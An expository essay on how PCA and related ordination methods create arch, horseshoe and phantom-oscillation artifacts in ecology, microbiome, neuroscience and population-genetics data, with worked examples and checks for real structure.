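| | Sp. 1 | Sp. 2 | Sp. 3 | Sp. 4 | Sp. 5 | Sp. 6 | Sp. 7 | Sp. 8 | Sp. 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Site 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Site 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
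| Site 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Site 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Site 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Site 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Neighbouring sites differ in the presence of two species, so the squared Euclidean distance between them is 2. From site 1, the squared distances to sites 2 through 7 are 2, 4, 6, 6, 6 and 6. Site 4 is the first with no species in common with site 1.

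The path starts as a staircase with perpendicular steps, like the one in the previous section. But species 4 arrives between sites 1 and 2 and leaves between sites 4 and 5, so the later step partly reverses the earlier one, and the distance from site 1 stops growing after site 4.

These are the PCA scores for the table. The last two columns come from correspondence analysis, which the next subsection explains.

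| | PC1 | PC2 | Correspondence axis 1 | Correspondence axis 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site 1 | −1.01 | 0.90 | −1.31 | 1.03 |
| Site 2 | −1.17 | 0.30 | −1.01 | 0.14 |
| Site 3 | −0.81 | −0.63 | −0.57 | −0.64 |
| Site 4 | 0 | −1.15 | 0 | −1.04 |
| Site 5 | 0.81 | −0.63 | 0.57 | −0.64 |
| Site 6 | 1.17 | 0.30 | 1.01 | 0.14 |
| Site 7 | 1.01 | 0.90 | 1.31 | 1.03 |

PC1 explains 47% of the variance and PC2 30%. The plot is a horseshoe in the strict sense because the sites at the two ends of the shore turn inward, leaving sites 2 and 6 outermost on PC1. Position along the shore is the only environmental factor that varies in the table, so, as at Boomer Lake, PC2 does not represent a second one.

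### Why PCA bends the ends inward

Correspondence analysis gives a plain arch for the same table, with all seven sites in their correct order on the first axis. It computes each site's score as a weighted average, whereas PCA uses a weighted sum.

In PCA, a species' weight on PC1 is proportional to the sum of the scores of the sites where it occurs. In this table, a site's score is in turn proportional to the sum of its species' weights. Species 1 occurs only at site 1, so its weight is 1.01 (ignoring signs), while species 3 occurs at three sites and has a weight of 3.00. The species at site 1 have weights of 1.01, 2.18 and 3.00. Site 2 has species 4 instead of species 1, and its total is larger because species 4 occurs at three sites and has a weight of 1.99. The species at the very end of the shore are the best markers of the end, but their weights are small because they occur at so few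 sites.

Ter Braak and Prentice describe Mark Hill's procedure for correspondence analysis, known as reciprocal averaging. It starts with arbitrary scores for the sites and gives each species the average score of the sites where it occurs. Each site then gets the average score of its species. After rescaling, the cycle repeats until the scores stop changing. If the sites start in the right order, each species' average comes from a stretch of shore slightly further along than the one before, so the species and then the sites come out in order, and site 1 stays outside site 2 in every cycle.

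Averaging still compresses the ends of the axis, which ecologists call the edge effect. Every step along the shore replaces one species, but the gaps between neighboring sites on correspondence axis 1 shrink from 0.57 in the middle to 0.44 and then 0.30 at the end.

Shared absences ("double zeros") make PCA's bend worse because Euclidean distance counts them as full agreement. A species missing from both sites adds nothing to the squared distance between them, just like a species present at both. Suppose the surveyors had missed species 1, 2, 8 and 9. Sites 1 and 7 would then have one species each, and the squared distances from site 1 to sites 2 through 7 would be 1, 2, 4, 4, 3 and 2. Site 7, at the far end of the shore, would seem as close to site 1 as site 3 is. On PC1, site 1 would score only 0.56 (again ignoring signs), while sites 2 and 3 would both score 0.99.

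Eddy van der Maarel noticed that the Euclidean distance between sites falls at the species-poor ends of a gradient, but he still preferred it to similarity measures that drop to zero and stay there. Correspondence analysis gives absences no weight in its averages, so two sites do not look similar merely because both have few species.

### Attitudes, graves and vegetation

Louis Guttman found the curve in attitude surveys. In his perfect scale, the person in row $i$ agrees with the first $i$ statements and none of the others. Two people who are $m$ rows apart therefore answer exactly $m$ statements differently, and the squared distance between them is $m$. The rows form the same perpendicular staircase as before, except that the squared distance doesn't level off as it does with a moving band.

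Archaeologists found the curve useful. In 1971 the statistician David Kendall studied the Celtic cemetery of Münsingen-Rain in Switzerland. Quantargo's *Hodson's Munsingen Data Set* gives a table of 59 graves by 70 kinds of artifact from the site. Because fashions come and go, each kind of artifact appears mainly in graves from a limited period. Kendall applied multidimensional scaling to the similarities between graves, and the graves fell along a horseshoe in order of date. He attributed the bend to an upper limit on the distances between graves.

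His method also reduced the problem. In code on RDocumentation, a site that hosts manuals for the programming language R, the method counts the artifacts that each pair of graves shares, then applies the same operation to the table of counts, so that two graves are similar if they resemble the same other graves. In the seven-site table, site 1 shares no species with sites 4 or 5, but after the second pass its similarity to them is 2 and 1, respectively. Its similarity to sites 6 and 7 is still 0.

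Ecologists saw the arch as a fault because they wanted each axis to be a separate gradient. Papers from 1970 onwards used simulated vegetation to study it. In 1977 Gauch, Whittaker and Wentworth attributed it to the bell-shaped response of species and the way similarity between sites falls off with separation. Hill and Gauch went further in 1980, calling the arch "simply a mathematical artifact, corresponding to no real structure in the data".

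In the same year and journal, van der Maarel objected in *On the Interpretability of Ordination Diagrams* that some arches made ecological sense. One came from 38 consecutive one-metre plots on a Swedish lakeshore. He divided the transect into three parts. Moving down the slope, the soil gets wetter in the part above low water, flooding lasts for more of the year in the next part, and the water gets deeper in the part that is always submerged. The environmental gradient therefore changed along the slope, and he credited PCA with showing this.

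The three zones may well be real, but the horseshoe is poor evidence for them because any long turnover of species would produce a curve with two arms and a bend. Van der Maarel suggested splitting such data into subsets and analysing each separately. When colleagues did this for a limestone grassland, the subsets also gave horseshoes, but weaker ones, as expected if the bend comes from turnover.

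His doubts about the bell curve were better founded. In the European vegetation tables he knew, wedge-shaped responses were common and bell curves were almost an exception. Some of those tables still produced horseshoes, so the arch does not depend on bell-shaped responses.

### Detrended correspondence analysis

Hill and Gauch's remedy was detrended correspondence analysis, which flattens the arch and then stretches the ends of the gradient.

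Ter Braak and Prentice explain why the arch appears. If the first axis has put the species in order, folding it in the middle so that its ends meet gives an axis that is half as long and has no linear correlation with the original. This folded axis is a strong candidate for the second axis even though it contains no new information. A real second gradient, such as soil type on a shore where moisture matters most, becomes the second axis only if it separates the species more than the folded axis does. The arch can therefore push a real gradient to the third or fourth axis, where analysts are likely to miss it.

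Detrended correspondence analysis removes the arch by cutting the first axis into segments (26 by default) and subtracting the average second-axis score within each one. *Detrended Correspondence Analysis* describes repeating this several times with shifted boundaries so that the result depends less on where the cuts fall. The method also smooths across segments and does all this inside the averaging cycle.

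A crude version of detrending by segments, applied to the seven sites, shows why the number of segments worried people. With three segments (sites 1 and 2, sites 3 to 5, sites 6 and 7), the second-axis scores become 0.44, −0.44, 0.13, −0.26, 0.13, −0.44 and 0.44. This replaces the arch with an equally meaningless zigzag. With seven segments, one per site, every score is zero.

The other correction, rescaling, deals with the crowded ends of the axis. It measures the spread of species scores within each site. This spread is too small near the ends, so rescaling expands the segments there and contracts those in the middle until the spread is 1 everywhere. One unit on the axis is then the standard deviation of a typical species' curve, so sites four units apart should have no species in common.

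Ter Braak and Prentice give an example in which the second axis had a plausible meaning. Opdam and colleagues had recorded 51 bird species in 526 grid cells near Amerongen in the Netherlands. After detrending, the first axis was 5.6 units long and ran from open to closed landscape. The second was 5.3 units long, and Opdam and colleagues interpreted it as a change from wet to drier habitats. Ter Braak and Prentice could fit a surface with a clear peak for 13 of the 20 most common species, and the peaks lay close to the scores the method had assigned.

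### The dispute over detrending

Wartenberg, Ferson and Rohlf (1987), in *Putting things in order*, argued that the curve is the actual shape of the data. Under simple assumptions, sites along a gradient form a curved structure in the space of species, which psychologists call the circumplex, archaeologists the horseshoe and ecologists the arch. Wartenberg and colleagues judged detrended correspondence analysis no better than the older methods and perhaps worse. They advised showing the arch in two dimensions, unscaled, while remembering that it is a one-dimensional form.

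Peet, Knox and colleagues (1988) replied in defence of detrending. Simulations from those years supported both sides. Ter Braak simulated two known gradients and found that detrending recovered them much better than plain correspondence analysis. The improvement came from flattening the arch, not from rescaling. Kenkel and Orlóci found that detrending outperformed the plain method when the two gradients differed in length, but that it sometimes collapsed and distorted the result. Minchin found that it could flatten a real gradient. Pielou had already warned that the method was "overzealous".

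Ter Braak and Prentice advised against routine rescaling and proposed a gentler correction than detrending by segments. In theory, bell-shaped responses along one gradient make the second axis a quadratic function of the first and the third a cubic, so their method makes each new axis uncorrelated with the powers of the earlier ones, up to the fourth. This removes the predicted shapes and leaves other patterns alone, but it would also remove part of a real gradient that peaked in the middle of the main one.

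Much of the dispute over detrending arose because the two sides were addressing different questions. Wartenberg and colleagues were right that the sites lie on a curve, and flattening the curve makes the plotted distances between them less accurate. But leaving the arch in place doesn't help determine whether a second gradient exists, which is the problem detrending was meant to solve.

The disagreement over detrending lasted. When a user asked whether ADE-4, an ecological statistics package from Lyon, had options for detrending, Thioulouse (1999) passed on Daniel Chessel's answer that it had none, because Chessel regarded the arch as an unwanted consequence of averaging in both directions and detrending as unclear and dependent on the software. By 2006, according to Holland and Patzkowsky's *Reevaluating the Utility of Detrended Correspondence Analysis and Non-Metric Multidimensional Scaling*,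 most of the literature favored non-metric multidimensional scaling, which uses only the rank order of the dissimilarities. Arches also occur with that method.

### Which measures of resemblance bend a gradient

In principal coordinates analysis, the ecologist chooses the dissimilarity measure, and that choice can create or remove a curve. Podani and Miklos examined this choice together with the type of gradient. They found that several widely used coefficients produced arches even for perfectly linear data, in which no species peaks partway along the gradient.

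The Bray–Curtis dissimilarity, which divides the total difference in abundance between two sites by their total abundance, illustrates how this can happen. If every species doubles in abundance from site A to site B and again from B to C, the dissimilarity is 0.33 between A and B, 0.33 between B and C, and 0.60 between A and C. The three sites cannot lie on a straight line, because the dissimilarity between A and C would then have to be 0.67.

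Podani and Miklos also found that a change in the number of species can be enough to produce a horseshoe. In a table like Guttman's, where each site has all the species of the previous site plus one more, even more of the measures gave a horseshoe. The exception was the Manhattan metric, which adds up the absolute differences. Two sites $m$ places apart differ in $m$ species, so their Manhattan distance is $m$ and the sites fit exactly on a straight line. Their Euclidean distance is $\sqrt m$, which produces the arch.

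The same arithmetic explains why raising the dissimilarities to a high power, a remedy Podani and Miklos tested, can reduce the arch. Classical scaling squares distances. Using the fourth power of $\sqrt m$ instead gives $m^2$, the squared distance on a straight line, and the arch disappears. In the seven-site table, the fourth powers from site 1 are 4, 16, 36, 36, 36 and 36. They still level off, so the remedy can weaken the curve but not remove it. According to the manual for PAST, a statistics program from the University of Oslo, exponents of 4 or 6 instead of 2 may reduce the horseshoe. Podani and Miklos recommended the remedy only alongside a standard analysis. Their examples include both circles and curves that arise from very different kinds of data.

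### Microbes in soil and on carcasses

DNA sequencing gave ecologists tables with far more species and zeros, and horseshoes appeared in projections of these tables too. Morton, Toran and colleagues (2017), in *Uncovering the Horseshoe Effect in Microbial Analyses*, traced the horseshoe to the levelling off of distance, which they call saturation. They first built a band table like the one above, with ten species per sample, and PCA of this table produced a horseshoe.

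Morton and colleagues reanalysed 88 soil samples from across the United States. Correspondence analysis gave a horseshoe that followed soil pH. The distance from the first sample rose sharply at pH 3 and 4 and began to level off at about pH 5. When they sorted the samples by pH and the microbes by the average pH at which each occurred, a band appeared in the table, because few microbes in acid soils also live in alkaline ones.

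A second dataset came from 120 dead mice left to decompose on soil and sampled over about eight weeks. The distance here was UniFrac, which compares communities by how much of the evolutionary tree they share and cannot exceed 1. This distance had not quite levelled off by the end but was close to its maximum. The samples again formed a horseshoe in the plot, ordered by time since death.

To test the explanation, Morton and colleagues designed a distance that does not saturate. It measures how far the abundances in one sample would have to move along the sorted list of species to match those in another, so two samples that share no species can still be near or far apart. With this distance, the horseshoe disappeared in both datasets. This supports saturation as the cause of the bend, but the straight line is not new evidence about soils, because the distance takes the order by pH as an input.

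The same caution applies to their statistics. They compared soils below pH 3 with soils above pH 8 using a permutation test based on pseudo-$F$, the ratio of variation between groups to variation within them. This ratio rose from 3.8 with the usual chi-squared distance to 650.5 with the new distance. For the first and last days of decomposition, it rose from 25.5 to 439.8. A distance designed to grow with the difference in pH will separate the extremes of pH, so the larger ratios are not new evidence of a difference. The $P$ value for the soils hardly changed, from 0.0004 to 0.0003.

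Morton and colleagues conclude that the horseshoe is a sign of microbes replacing one another along a gradient, and therefore not an artifact. *Applications and Comparison of Dimensionality Reduction Methods for Microbiome Data*, a later review, considers the horseshoe unlikely to come from a real effect and attributes it to the limits of the dissimilarity measures. Both accept that the horseshoe arises when real species turnover is measured with a distance that saturates.

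Ecologists therefore still read an arch or a horseshoe as a sign of one dominant gradient with a large turnover of species along it. They order the sites along the curve, not along PC1, and identify the gradient using an independent measurement, such as pH or days since death. They no longer take the bend as evidence of a second gradient. One may still exist, because the bend can hide other patterns on the second axis, according to the review. To find out whether moisture also matters in the 88 soils, an ecologist could compare wet and dry soils of the same pH.

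## Oscillating components from smooth signals and shifted copies

Brain recordings are ordered in time, much as ecological surveys are ordered along a shore or a pH gradient, and PCA of these recordings gives components that rise and fall like waves. Because the brain also produces real rhythms, neuroscientists may easily mistake these components for them. In *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis*, Max Shinn (2023) showed that PCA can produce sinusoidal components, which he called phantom oscillations, from data that contain no oscillation.

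Shinn identified two causes of oscillating components. One is smoothness, meaning each value is close to those just before and after it. The other is shifts, where the same signal appears in different neurons or recordings at slightly different times or places. Almost all neuroscience data have at least one of these properties. He supported the argument with proofs, simulations and real recordings. Shinn (2024) released the code for his plots as *figures from pca paper*. It uses simulated 1/f noise (noise whose slow fluctuations are larger than its fast ones), functional MRI scans and recordings from monkeys. Some of the monkey recordings come from a 2002 experiment by Roitman and Shadlen, in which the animals judged the direction of moving dots.

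### Smooth noise

A small example shows how smoothness alone produces waves. Suppose many channels each record pure noise, independent of all the others, and the equipment adds each value to the one before it. Within a channel, every value then has variance 2, neighbouring values have covariance 1, and values further apart are unrelated. Treat the channels as items and the $T$ time points as measurements. The covariance matrix has 2 on the diagonal, 1 next to it and 0 elsewhere, and its eigenvectors are exact sine waves:

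$$u^{(k)}_t=\sin\frac{\pi kt}{T+1},\qquad \lambda_k=4\cos^2\frac{\pi k}{2(T+1)} .$$

PC1 is half a period of a sine, PC2 is a full period, and PC3 is one and a half periods. With five time points, they explain 37%, 30% and 20% of the variance. Without the smoothing, each component would explain 20%, and the choice of components would be arbitrary. No individual channel oscillates, and the channels have only the equipment's smoothing in common.

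The share of variance that the leading components explain depends on the amount of smoothing. With 100 time points, the same light smoothing gives PC1 only 2% of the variance. Smoothing over a longer stretch moves variance into the slowest waves, as a longer reach did for the exponential kernel.

Analysts often add this smoothness themselves. In *Principal component projections achieve frequency decomposition on resting-state fMRI data*, Li and Mukherjee found that components with lower variance had higher frequencies in scans of people who were not performing a task. The trend became stronger after they smoothed the scans in time with a Gaussian filter, a common step in preparing such data.

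Smoothness across space has the same effect. Dyer and Kording note that by 1992 researchers had found Fourier-like components in PCA of photographs, which appear because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar brightness. They compare PCA of smooth data to a low-pass filter, which keeps slow changes and discards fast ones, so many different signals look alike afterwards.

Shinn showed that traditional cross-validation does not detect phantom oscillations. In the noise example, a researcher could compute the components from half of the channels and check how much variance they explain in the other half. The held-out channels are just as smooth, so the same sine waves explain the same 37%, 30% and 20%. The components are reproducible because smoothness is a real and stable property of the data. Shinn therefore proposed other procedures for detecting phantom oscillations.

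One clue that the waves are an artifact is that their period depends on the length of the recording. PC1 in the example spans half a period whether the channels record for ten seconds or ten minutes, so cutting the recording in half also halves the period, whereas a real rhythm of ten cycles per second would keep its frequency.

The order of the frequencies is another clue. According to *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024), phantom oscillations have a different frequency in each component, and lower frequencies explain more variance. The paper applies this test to a neural network that learned to predict properties of atomic nuclei and represented each proton number as a list of learned values. In a plot of the first two components, even and odd proton numbers formed separate groups. Smoothness would not produce this split, because it would place neighbouring numbers close together, and zigzag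 patterns would appear only in the last components.

### Shifted copies of one signal

Shifted copies of a single signal can also produce waves. Kobak, Brendel and colleagues (2016), in *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data*, developed a variant of PCA that separates neural activity related to a stimulus, a decision and the passage of time. In one of their datasets, monkeys felt two vibrations on a fingertip, 3 seconds apart, and pressed a button to report which had the higher frequency. The data covered 832 neurons in the prefrontal cortex, recorded over many sessions.

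An earlier version of the work, *Demixed principal component analysis of population activity in higher cortical areas* (2014), drew attention to the components related to the monkey's decision. The second and third closely resembled the first and second time derivatives of the leading one. The explanation starts with a simplified population in which every neuron carries the same bell-shaped signal $z(t)$, and neuron $i$ carries it with strength $a_i$. Put the strengths in a vector $\mathbf a$. The population's activity is $\mathbf x(t)=\mathbf a\,z(t)$, which always lies on one line, and the covariance matrix

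$$C=\sum_t \mathbf x(t)\mathbf x(t)^T=\mathbf a\mathbf a^T\sum_t z(t)^2$$

has only one non-zero eigenvalue. PCA correctly finds one component.

Now suppose that the timing differs a little between sessions, so that neuron $i$ runs ahead by a small amount $\tau_i$. To first order,

$$x_i(t)=a_i\,z(t+\tau_i)\approx a_i\,z(t)+a_i\tau_i\,z'(t).$$

Write $\mathbf b$ for the vector with entries $a_i\tau_i$. The covariance matrix becomes

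$$C\approx \mathbf a\mathbf a^T\sum_t z^2+\mathbf b\mathbf b^T\sum_t z'^2+(\mathbf a\mathbf b^T+\mathbf b\mathbf a^T)\sum_t zz' .$$

The last sum is close to zero for a bump that starts and ends at the same level, because $zz'$ is the derivative of $z^2/2$. The vectors $\mathbf a$ and $\mathbf b$ are perpendicular if the shifts are measured from their $a_i^2$-weighted average. The matrix then has two components, one following $z(t)$ and the other following $z'(t)$.

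The derivative of a bump is positive while the bump rises and negative while it falls, so it looks like one cycle of a wave. The next term in the approximation adds a component like $z''(t)$, which changes sign twice, and further terms add more sign changes. A bump with no oscillation thus produces components with rising frequencies, even though no neuron in the population responds with the shape of $z'$ or $z''$.

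When the bump is a Gaussian with standard deviation $w$, and the shifts are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$ and unrelated to the strengths, a classical identity known as Mehler's formula gives the answer without the approximation. Each component has $r$ times the variance of the one before it, where

$$r=\frac{q-1}{q+1},\qquad q=\sqrt{1+2\sigma^2/w^2}.$$

| Spread of the shifts | PC1 | PC2 | PC3 |
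|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the bump's width | 97% | 3% | 0.1% |
| Half the width | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| Equal to the width | 73% | 20% | 5% |
| Twice the width | 50% | 25% | 13% |

Small timing errors therefore add a minor second component, but when the shifts are as large as the bump, that component accounts for a fifth of the variance.

Smoothness and shifts lead to similar plots for different reasons. The noise channels had no signal in common, whereas the neurons here all have the same signal. The period depends on the length of the recording for smooth noise, but on the width of the bump and the spread of the shifts for shifted bumps. Cutting empty time from the ends of the recording would therefore leave the shifted components almost unchanged, so a component that keeps its period in a shorter recording might still be a phantom oscillation.

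When shifts are large enough to cover the whole recording, the components no longer look like derivatives of a bump. In a blog demonstration, Konstantin (2012) built a 250-point signal from 50 random levels, each held for five points. He then made 1,000 copies, each shifted by a random amount, with points shifted off one end returning at the other. PCA of these copies gave sine and cosine waves.

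As in Park's lattice systems, every shifted copy is equally likely, so the components are waves whatever the signal's shape. The shape only determines which wave comes first. A signal of random levels contains many slow waves of roughly similar average strength, so its leading component may well have a frequency that was strong by chance in that draw.

### Rotations in the motor cortex

The most prominent dispute over shifts concerns how the brain controls movement. One tradition treats neurons in the motor cortex as encoding features of a movement, such as its direction or speed. Mark Churchland, John Cunningham and colleagues (2012), in *Neural population dynamics during reaching*, argued for a different view, in which the motor cortex is a dynamical system whose current state largely determines its next one. *Self-configuring feedback loops for sensorimotor control* summarises this view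 with two equations,

$$m(t)=G[r(t)],\qquad \tau\,\dot r(t)=h(r(t))+u(t),$$

where $r$ is the activity of the cortex, $m$ is the activity of the muscles, $h$ describes how the cortex drives itself and $u$ is input from elsewhere. If the cortex contained oscillators of several frequencies, it could combine them to produce the muscle pattern needed for a movement. Churchland and colleagues looked for such oscillations while monkeys reached for targets, and they found a brief one across the population, at about 5 cycles per second.

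Their method, jPCA, first subtracts each neuron's average response over all reaches, which leaves only the differences between reaches. PCA then reduces the population to six components. The last step fits $\dot{\mathbf x}=M\mathbf x$ to the path of these components, with the restriction $M^T=-M$. This makes the velocity $M\mathbf x$ always perpendicular to $\mathbf x$, so the fitted motion is a rotation. In the plane with the strongest rotation, the paths for different reaches turned in the same direction.

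Shifted copies can also produce such paths. With $z(t)$ on the horizontal axis and $z'(t)$ on the vertical axis, the path leaves the origin, moves right through the upper half of the plane while the bump rises, crosses the horizontal axis at the peak and returns through the lower half, making a clockwise loop. A reach that excites the neurons half as much gives a loop half the size. If a reach suppresses the neurons, $z$ and $z'$ both change sign, and the loop moves to the other side of the origin but is still clockwise. Neurons that respond in a consistent order can therefore produce rotations in the same direction for every reach without any oscillator.

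Simulations support this. Churchland and colleagues had compared their recordings with simulated neurons tuned to velocity, which showed little or no rotation. *Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching Are Better Explained by a Dynamical System* added delays to such a model, simulating 200 neurons, each with a preferred direction of movement, during reaches in 13 directions that lasted 300 to 400 milliseconds. The delay between a neuron's activity and the movement varied across neurons with a standard deviation of 72 milliseconds, about as large as the standard deviation of a bell-shaped speed curve of that duration. The population activity now rotated, and all components after the second looked like a series of Fourier waves that no single neuron contained.

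Lebedev and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings*, easily obtained rotations from simple simulations that did not imitate any important property of the motor cortex. They argued that jPCA only illustrates the delays between neurons unless someone connects the rotations to a specific function.

Defenders of the dynamical view can accept that delays create rotations and still argue that delays do not fully explain the recordings. *Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching* supports this argument with a permutation test that reassigns each neuron's responses among the different reaches while preserving the overall relationships between neurons. The rotations depended specifically on which response belonged to which reach in the real recordings and in a model with genuine dynamics, but not in a simulation of tuning plus delays. This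 is evidence against the simulated model, although a more elaborate model of tuning might show the same dependence as the recordings.

Lebedev and colleagues also shuffled Churchland's data across reaches. Other methods still found rotations in the shuffled data, but jPCA did not. Lebedev and colleagues attributed this to the first step of jPCA, which removes whatever the reaches have in common, including any firing order they share. They concluded that the data contain a simple sequence that jPCA can miss. The result also supports Churchland and colleagues on a narrower point, that a common firing order is not enough to produce rotations in jPCA. The differences in activity between reaches must also be coordinated across neurons.

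Even a rotation that survives these controls may not originate in the motor cortex. *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller* trained five monkeys to hold a posture while a device pushed the arm about 3 centimetres. Activity rotated in both the motor cortex and the somatosensory cortex, which processes touch and limb position. In the same study, artificial networks that controlled a model arm showed rotations even without recurrent connections, the links through which a network drives itself, so feedback from the moving arm was enough to produce them.

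Other researchers treat the delays themselves as the finding. *Neuronal travelling waves explain rotational dynamics in experimental datasets and modelling* proposes that waves of activity travel across the cortex and arrive at one neuron after another. The rotation would then be a projection of a real physical process, but not of an oscillator that generates muscle commands. The question matters beyond studies of reaching, because researchers have applied jPCA to visual, prefrontal and parietal areas in monkeys, to the human motor cortex, and to mice and rats.

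Several of these accounts predict rotation in a jPCA plot, so the rotation alone cannot show which is right. The permutation test is stronger evidence for the dynamical view, because a simple ordering of delays fails it. Neither test shows that the cortex generates the rotation on its own. Testing that would require disturbing the activity or cutting off the feedback to see whether the rotation continues.

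Dyer and Kording cite jPCA as an example of a general trade-off. They suggest that methods with fewer restrictions than PCA can describe complicated data better. For instance, a method that recognises a pattern wherever it occurs would treat shifted copies of a bump as one bump. But a flexible method can also find structure that isn't there. Recognising shifted copies also would not help with smooth noise, which has no common pattern to recognise. They conclude that any result of dimensionality reduction is compatible with many possible realities.

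### Waves on maps of human genes

Data on a map can vary smoothly in two directions. From the 1970s, Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and colleagues collected the frequencies of gene variants in populations across continents, applied PCA and coloured a map by the scores on each component. In Europe, PC1 ran from the south-east to the north-west, and they interpreted it as a sign of farmers spreading from the Near East. PC3 had a peak north of the Black Sea, which they connected with an expansion of herders from the steppe.

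John Novembre and Matthew Stephens (2008), in *Interpreting principal component analyses of spatial population genetic variation*, simulated populations on a grid, each exchanging migrants with its neighbours at a constant rate, with no expansions and no preferred direction. The first two components were still perpendicular gradients. The third was a saddle, high in two opposite corners and low in the other two, and the fourth had its peak or its lowest point in the middle. These patterns resembled the maps of Cavalli-Sforza and colleagues. When the simulated populations lived along a line, the components were sinusoids.

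The reason is close to the one for the staircase. Suppose that in each generation a population takes a fraction $m$ of its members from each neighbour. This averaging multiplies the list of gene frequencies by $I-mL$, where $L$ is the Laplacian of the grid. Chance adds an independent change to each population, because only some people have children and each child inherits a random half of a parent's genes. For a pattern that $L$ multiplies by $\mu$, the variance $\lambda$ settles where what survives the averaging, plus the new random changes of size $c$, equals $\lambda$ again:

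$$\lambda=(1-m\mu)^2\lambda+c,\qquad \lambda=\frac{c}{1-(1-m\mu)^2}\approx\frac{c}{2m\mu}.$$

Variance is again inversely proportional to $\mu$, so the smoothest patterns come first. Migration erases sharp local differences within a few generations but takes much longer to even out differences between opposite ends of a continent.

On a grid, the eigenvectors are products of a cosine in one direction and a cosine in the other, and their values of $\mu$ add up. For nine populations in a square, the first four patterns are, apart from their scale,

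$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0&-1\\1&0&-1\\1&0&-1\end{pmatrix},\quad
\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\0&0&0\\-1&-1&-1\end{pmatrix},\quad
\begin{pmatrix}1&0&-1\\0&0&0\\-1&0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad
\begin{pmatrix}-2&1&-2\\1&4&1\\-2&1&-2\end{pmatrix},$$

with about 26%, 26%, 13% and 9% of the variance. They are the two gradients, the saddle and the mound. The first two have equal variance, so on a square the direction of the main gradient is arbitrary. (The mound shares its variance with a second saddle.) Park derives the corresponding waves for lattices in any number of dimensions whose edges wrap around.

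The order of the components depends on the shape of the territory. On a rectangle, PC1 is a gradient along the length. If the rectangle is more than twice as long as it is wide, PC2 is a full wave along the length, and the gradient across the width comes later. The direction of a gradient on a continental map may therefore reflect the continent's outline and where researchers took their samples.

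Novembre and Stephens argued that the maps were not good evidence for the migrations, not that the migrations never happened. Later simulations made the original interpretation even harder to defend. Olivier François and colleagues (2010), in *Principal Component Analysis under Population Genetic Models of Range Expansion and Admixture*, simulated farmers expanding across Europe. In many of the simulations, the gradient on PC1 ran at right angles to the expansion, because chance differences between groups at the advancing front grew as the groups moved forward.

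DNA from ancient skeletons has since shown that farmers did spread into Europe from Anatolia, and that people from the steppe arrived later. This evidence shows when these groups arrived and what ancestry they had, which PCA maps of living people cannot do.

The gradients are still useful for tracing ancestry. In *Genes mirror geography within Europe* (2008), Novembre and colleagues plotted the first two components for 1,387 Europeans, and the result resembled a map of the continent. Gradual mixing between neighbours predicts this arrangement, so a person's position in the plot is a good guide to where their ancestors lived.

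## Checks that separate an ordering effect from a real turn or cycle

PCA produces curves from many kinds of ordered data, including data from shores, brain recordings and maps of genes. The mathematics behind these curves also predicts their details, such as how often each component changes sign and where it turns, so an analyst can check the predictions against real data. A curve that matches them needs no explanation beyond the ordering, although the data may still contain a real event that the comparison misses. If a curve doesn't match, something other than a plain ordering has shaped it, but the comparison doesn't identify what.

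### Two short paths

Two paths of nine positions each can serve as test cases. The first is a simulated random walk in 64 dimensions, built from the first 512 binary digits of π after the point, which behave like coin flips. Each of its eight steps uses 64 digits, one per dimension, and moves by +1 where the digit is 1 and by −1 where it is 0. The second path has a real turn. It takes three equal steps in one direction, then turns at a right angle at position 4 and takes five steps in the new direction.

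The table compares both with the exact values for nine positions joined by equal perpendicular steps. The signs are chosen so that the ends of each path score high on PC2.

| | Perpendicular steps | Simulated walk | Path with a corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance on PC1 | 62% | 60% | 85% |
| Variance on PC2 | 16% | 19% | 15% |
| Variance on PC3 | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Sign changes in PC1, PC2, PC3 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, none |
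| Lowest point of PC2, all nine positions | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Lowest point of PC2, positions 1 to 5 only | 3 | 3 | 4 |

### Frequencies and shares of variance

Smooth data with an open ordering give half a period on PC1, a full period on PC2, one and a half periods on PC3, and so on, with each component explaining less variance than the one before. In short or noisy data, sign changes are easier to count than periods. The simulated walk has the expected one, two and three sign changes on PC1, PC2 and PC3.

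An ordering effect alone would not be expected to produce a component that changes sign many times and still explains more variance than smoother ones. The split between even and odd proton numbers in the network that learned about atomic nuclei is an example of such a component. A normal order of frequencies does not rule out a real turn, because the path with a corner also has one sign change on PC1 and two on PC2.

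Shares of variance give a little more information. The simulated walk's shares are close to those for perpendicular steps, while the path with a corner has 85% on PC1 because five of its eight steps go the same way. Its PC2 share, 15%, looks ordinary. Moore and Ahmed (2017), in *High Dimensional Random Walks Can Appear Low Dimensional*, simulated walks of different lengths and dimensions. The PC1 share averaged close to 61% in all of them, but individual walks varied much more when there were few dimensions. A PC1 share of 85% would therefore be surprising for a walk in 100 dimensions and much less so for a walk in three. The shares also depend on how quickly similarity fades, so a departure from 61% and 15% rules out only the plain walk.

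Nearly equal variances on PC1 and PC2 are weak evidence for a loop, because an open ordering in which similarity fades quickly with distance has them too. If the difference between the two variances is smaller than the sampling error, the individual components are also unreliable, and a small change in the data can swap or mix them.

Climate scientists often meet this problem when they apply PCA to maps of air pressure or temperature recorded over many years. They call the resulting spatial patterns empirical orthogonal functions. A common test, proposed by North and colleagues in 1982, puts the sampling error of a variance $\lambda$ at about $\lambda\sqrt{2/N}$ for $N$ independent samples. *Challenges and alternatives to empirical orthogonal functions for earth system data*, a 2026 guide by Shields, DeSantis and colleagues, gives an example from winter air pressure over the North Atlantic,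 where the second pattern explains 14.9% of the variance and the third 11.5%. The record covers 44 winters. If each counts as one sample, the error on the 14.9% figure is about 3.2 percentage points, nearly as large as the 3.4-point gap between the two patterns.

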